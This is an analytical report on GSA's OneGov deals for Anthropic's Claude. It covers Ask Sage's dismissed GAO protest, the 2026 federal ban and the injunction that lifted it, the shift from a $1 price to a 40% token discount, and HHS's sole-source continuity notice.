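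Tillipman would go further than the FAR. She wants binding prices for after a promotion ends, limits on pilot projects and a record of how dependent each agency is becoming. She would also require every vendor that joins OneGov to publish its full terms. Publishing the terms would cost almost nothing. Limiting pilots is more awkward, because an agency can't keep a trial small while offering Claude to its whole staff. But 500 users may well be enough to find out whether a tool works, and far fewer employees would have to change their habits if the agency stopped using it.

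### Ask Sage's protest

Ask Sage raised several of these objections seven months before Tillipman's paper. In its protest, filed with GAO on 15 August 2025, the company asked GSA to cancel the part of Carahsoft's contract that contained the $1 arrangement.

Apart from its claims about security, Ask Sage mainly attacked the price, arguing that an unlimited annual license for $1 was inconsistent with commercial practice. Bell (2025), in *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*, traced this argument to the rules on commercial purchases in FAR Part 12 and gave the usual price of such products as $20 to $35 per user per month. This is an odd use of those rules, since officials check that prices are reasonable mainly to keep the government from paying too much. But the complaint has some basis, because GSA says on its website that OneGov prices should reflect "real market conditions" and not "arbitrary values",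 and $1 for a whole department is an arbitrary price.

Ask Sage also warned of "an impermissible vendor lock-in scenario" and said the deal would frustrate full and open competition in the future. Chaillan, its chief executive, complained to Washington Technology about one-year deals with "no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five". Tillipman later made the same criticism, which GSA has not answered.

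GSA's answer on competition is that agencies buying through OneGov must still follow the ordering procedures in FAR 8.4, which it describes as obtaining quotes and documenting that sellers had a fair opportunity. (The rewrite of the FAR has since moved key parts of these procedures into GSA's own manual, National Law Review reported.) But the procedures require little for a $1 order. According to *RFO 8.4 / GSAR 538.7103* (2026), a guide for vendors, a contracting officer can place an order below the "micro-purchase threshold", the limit for very small purchases, with any Schedule contractor that can meet the need. The price that Ask Sage objected to therefore also let most agencies buy Claude without comparing it with anything else.

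The ordering rules matter more at renewal, when a large agency would be spending millions and would normally have to seek quotes. A rival could then make an offer, but it would be competing with a product the staff already knew, which is the disadvantage Ask Sage complained about.

The protest also covered export controls, where Ask Sage had a point, and GSA's use of a reseller despite its stated preference for manufacturers. GSA says OneGov is in "an intentional transition period" and will move more of its offers to direct contracts over time, which seems a fair answer on the reseller.

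GAO dismissed the protest on 18 December 2025, in decision B-423827, without ruling on any of these claims. By law, it hears protests about contract awards and the invitations to bid that lead to them. It generally treats changes to an existing contract as "contract administration", which is outside its powers. GSA had introduced the $1 price by modifying Carahsoft's contract, and Ask Sage conceded that it wanted to undo the modification.

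An exception applies when a modification goes beyond the scope of the original contract, because the agency is then in effect making a new purchase without competition. Ask Sage made this argument only after GSA had asked GAO to dismiss the case. GAO decided that it didn't need to consider the argument because Ask Sage was not an "interested party", which means an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract.

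Ask Sage supplied Carahsoft, which had offered Ask Sage's products on the same Schedule contract since September 2024. Ask Sage had cited this as proof that it was in "the same competitive channel" as Anthropic. GAO accepted that the deal might hurt Ask Sage's sales, but held that a supplier's losses are not the direct interest the rule requires.

Very few companies can therefore bring such a case. AI companies that sell through Carahsoft have a reason to object but no standing, and Carahsoft has no reason to object. A competing reseller might have qualified if it could show that it would have bid for the work.

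GAO dismissed the protest against the OpenAI deal in nearly identical language, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts*. GAO has therefore never decided whether GSA acted properly in accepting a $1 price, and the dismissal is not evidence that GSA did.

Ask Sage had a commercial interest in the outcome, because agencies would have less reason to pay for its platform while they could get Claude for $1. Its claims therefore need checking, and it did overstate some of them. But if the deal was shutting out competitors, a competitor would be the first to notice.

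After the dismissal, Chaillan said the practice "guarantees the squandering of billions in taxpayer dollars". This is hard to believe, because even access for all of the roughly 3.4 million people in GSA's count would cost about $2.4 billion a year at $60 a month each. The waste would reach billions only if agencies kept nearly all of those seats at full price and got very little from them.

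## How the offer was withdrawn, restored and replaced

Six months into the offer, civilian agencies had to stop using Claude at short notice, for reasons unrelated to its price. How they coped is some evidence of whether they could do without it, and the terms Anthropic agreed with GSA in October 2026 show roughly what it would cost them to keep using it.

### The order to stop using Claude

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous lethal weapons, and the department refused, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared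 the company a "supply-chain risk" to national security.

GSA removed Anthropic from the Schedule and from USAi the same day. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reported that GSA's Josh Gruenbaum said the OneGov deal was terminated. Under Carahsoft's terms, agencies had expected to keep Claude until 10 August.

The president gave agencies that already used Claude six months to phase it out, but some moved much faster. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had given Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025 under the $1 offer. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported that a senior HHS official emailed staff on the evening of the order to say the department was "disabling enterprise Claude". NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* reported that staff could no longer log in by Monday.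 The Treasury and the State Department also confirmed that they were dropping Claude.

HHS could switch over a weekend largely because it already had substitutes. It had rolled out ChatGPT a couple of months before Claude, also through OneGov, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. Its press secretary said in Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* that staff could still use ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini. This supports the argument that cheap rival offers protect the buyer. Claude had also been available at HHS for less than three months, which gave the department little time to form habits around it.

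None of the three departments appears to have published what the switch cost. The most specific complaint came from one anonymous employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, who spoke to NOTUS before the switch was complete. The employee said Claude had "no substitute" for serious scientific work and that losing it would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". Eighteen months before March 2026 was September 2024, almost a year before the $1 offer, so the offer can't have created most of the dependence the employee described.

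The FDA was slower to stop using Claude than the rest of HHS. It had built Claude into Elsa, its own AI platform, and its staff could still use Claude there after HHS had shut off the general assistant. A banner on an internal website told them that Gemini would become the main model and encouraged them to start trying it. The delay is a small example of technical lock-in, which mostly did not affect the ready-made general assistant.

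The episode shows that agencies could do without Claude when the president told them to. It is much weaker evidence that they would stop using Claude over a higher price, because in February they did not have the option of paying to keep it.

### The injunction and the return to the Schedule

Anthropic sued on 9 March in the federal court for the Northern District of California (case 26-cv-01996-RFL). On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the other side from acting while the case continues. To get it, Anthropic had to show that it would probably win and would suffer lasting harm without it.

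Lin found that Anthropic would probably succeed in arguing that the government had retaliated against it for its speech and had not given it proper notice or a chance to respond. She also found that the Defense Department had probably exceeded its powers, because the law it relied on concerns sabotage by adversaries. According to Wiley Connect, she doubted the security concerns because the department had worked with Anthropic on the same terms for over a year. The injunction covered both the president's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's measures, and took effect on 2 April.

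The next day GSA (2026) withdrew its 27 February announcement and said it was restoring "the status quo in effect prior to February 27, 2026". Anthropic's models would return to the Schedule and to GSA Chat. GSA did not mention OneGov or the $1 price, but the status quo, taken literally, included that price because it was part of Carahsoft's Schedule contract.

The offer itself seems to have taken longer to come back. A copy of GSA's OneGov page stored on 1 May 2026, nine weeks after the removal, has no entry for Anthropic. GSA was listing Claude again by August, but does not seem to have announced the relisting.

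Purchases had resumed by May. The Federal Communications Commission signed orders with Carahsoft for Claude in May and July, according to contract records cited in FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). FedScoop did not report what the commission paid, so the May order does not show whether the $1 price was available then. It may have been, since a web page can lag behind a contract.

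Lin made her decision final on 27 August. Her order permanently blocks the measures against Anthropic but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

Anthropic then lost a parallel case over the Defense Department's designation of it as a supply-chain risk under a second law. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that the department had enough evidence to think Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge did not think the law treated a contractor's openly stated restrictions as that kind of risk.

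On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The California ruling matters more for civilian agencies because it blocks the president's order to them. That ruling was still in effect after Anthropic's defeat in Washington.

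### From a dollar to a discount

The $1 price was extended twice, first to 30 September and then, in an update to GSA's website on 17 September, to 31 October. The extensions added 82 days in total, more than the roughly nine weeks for which the offer was certainly missing from view. Neither GSA nor Anthropic described them as compensation, but an agency that regained access in the spring would have recovered the lost time.

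On 27 October GSA and Anthropic announced the replacement, a 40% discount on tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Agencies pay for what they use, with no minimum. The discount applies "across Claude models", Wilkinson reported, not only to Haiku and Sonnet. It also covers the API, the direct connection that agencies need to build their own tools on Claude. This partly addresses Ask Sage's complaint that agencies would pay regular fees for API access. Anthropic said the discount would reach purchases through cloud providers "in the coming months".

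OpenAI had moved to metered pricing a month earlier, while Google kept its nominal price.

| Product | Latest terms announced | Price | End date | Eligible buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 September 2026 | 50% off tokens | 31 December 2028 | All levels of government |
| Claude | 27 October 2026 | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | All levels of government |
| Gemini | 17 November 2026 (second extension) | $0.47 per agency | 28 February 2027 | Federal agencies |

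OpenAI's discount is larger, and the company also waived a monthly license fee of $15 per user, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). That doesn't necessarily make ChatGPT cheaper, because the companies set their own list prices and their models can use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

Google's extensions were hard to plan around. Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that the first ran out on Sunday 15 November and that GSA's website didn't show the second until that Tuesday. An agency that wanted to move its staff to Gemini would have had about three and a half months at the old price and no published price after that.

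The new Claude terms give agencies some of what critics of the $1 price had asked for, because agencies now know what their discount will be for more than two years. They still don't know what they will pay, because Anthropic can change its list prices and neither it nor GSA announced a ceiling on them. GSA described OpenAI's similar terms as "stable, discounted pricing", but those terms also fix only the percentage discount.

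So far, Anthropic does not appear to have "bought in", meaning offered a low price with the aim of recovering its losses through inflated prices later, since federal agencies now pay 40% less than the list price. That assessment could change if list prices rise sharply while agencies find it hard to stop using Claude.

It is also unclear whether GSA's new contract terms for AI apply to the agreement. GSA said that OpenAI's deal incorporates its "AI terms and conditions", which are meant to protect government data, but Anthropic did not mention them when it announced its own deal. The omission may be an oversight, but the terms are sensitive for Anthropic because GSA's spring draft would have barred AI systems from refusing lawful tasks on the basis of their makers' policies, which is close to what Anthropic and the Pentagon had fought over. GSA also planned to add the terms to Schedule contracts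 in general, so they may apply to orders for Claude through Carahsoft's contract whatever the October agreement contains.

### What metering does to a bill

A hypothetical agency with 1,000 employees, each using $30 of tokens a month at list price, would pay $360,000 a year before the discount and $216,000 after it. Under the old offer, it would have paid $1 on the original terms, or $1,000 at the later price of $1 per user.

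Suppose 50 of the 1,000 start using Claude to write software or work through large sets of documents, and each uses $600 of tokens a month. If the other 950 carry on as before, the yearly bill almost doubles, to $421,200, and the 50 heavy users account for just over half of it.

Both totals are below the $720,000 that 1,000 seats would cost for a year at Anthropic's mid-2026 price of $60 a month. If that price covers all of an employee's use, the metered discount is cheaper for any agency whose staff average less than $100 of tokens a month at list price. Under the discount, an agency also pays nothing for employees who never open the product, so it is less likely to keep paying for something it doesn't need.

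According to Wilkinson, the analyst firm Gartner warned that metered costs are hard to predict because vendors are not open about how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, wrote that a few "power users can drive a disproportionate share of costs", as the 50 do in the example. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly. A limit protects the budget, but the employees who reach it first may well be those who get the most out of Claude. An agency that tracked its use during the $1 period is better prepared to set a limit.

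### Growth in use and the HHS award

According to Anthropic, weekly users of Claude for Government grew about eightfold between February and late October 2026, and usage across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. Anthropic gave no absolute numbers, so usage may have started low and may still be small. HHS, for example, had not yet given Claude to its staff a year earlier.

The growth suggests that the ban did no lasting damage to demand. It is weaker evidence that agencies depend on Claude, because people use a product more when it is nearly free and when it improves. Anthropic added its coding and desktop tools in July, and almost all of the growth happened while the $1 price was nominally in force or suspended. The numbers for early 2027 should be more informative, because agencies will have received a few metered bills by then.

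Anthropic also estimated publicly that the new discounts would save the government $1 billion. If the whole saving comes from the 40% discount, the estimate assumes usage worth $2.5 billion at list price, for which governments would pay $1.5 billion. Anthropic did not say how long this would take, and the total presumably includes states and cities. Still, the estimate suggests that the company expects heavy paid use after a year of nearly free access, much as the analysts who called the offers an investment had predicted.

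The most direct evidence of dependence on Claude came from HHS. On 19 October, twelve days before the $1 price ended, it gave notice that it intended to make a sole-source award to Anthropic, meaning one without open competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that the department called it a "limited continuity of services award" and argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarizing and data analysis.

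In March, HHS had told its staff to move their work to ChatGPT or Gemini, which do all of these things. It then defined its requirement as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", which no other product could satisfy. Jessica Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She thought the department's reasoning amounted to "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going", which she said was not a normal justification.

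Tillipman is probably right about the justification. The notice is the clearest support yet for her warning about habit, because HHS had shown in March that it could turn Claude off, and in October it preferred not to. But the notice doesn't show that HHS was unable to stop using Claude, or that it would overpay by continuing. FedScoop reported no value for the award, and HHS issued the notice eight days before GSA announced the 40% discount. Perhaps HHS staff found Claude better than the alternatives, as the FDA employee did. If so, HHS could have said that and compared the products openly.

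HHS described the award as a stopgap until it could buy AI services from several companies through a competition. In June it had already asked companies for information about a pilot of advanced AI models and how to expand it across the department, according to G2Xchange's *Request for Information*. By late October it was still unclear whether the competition had begun.
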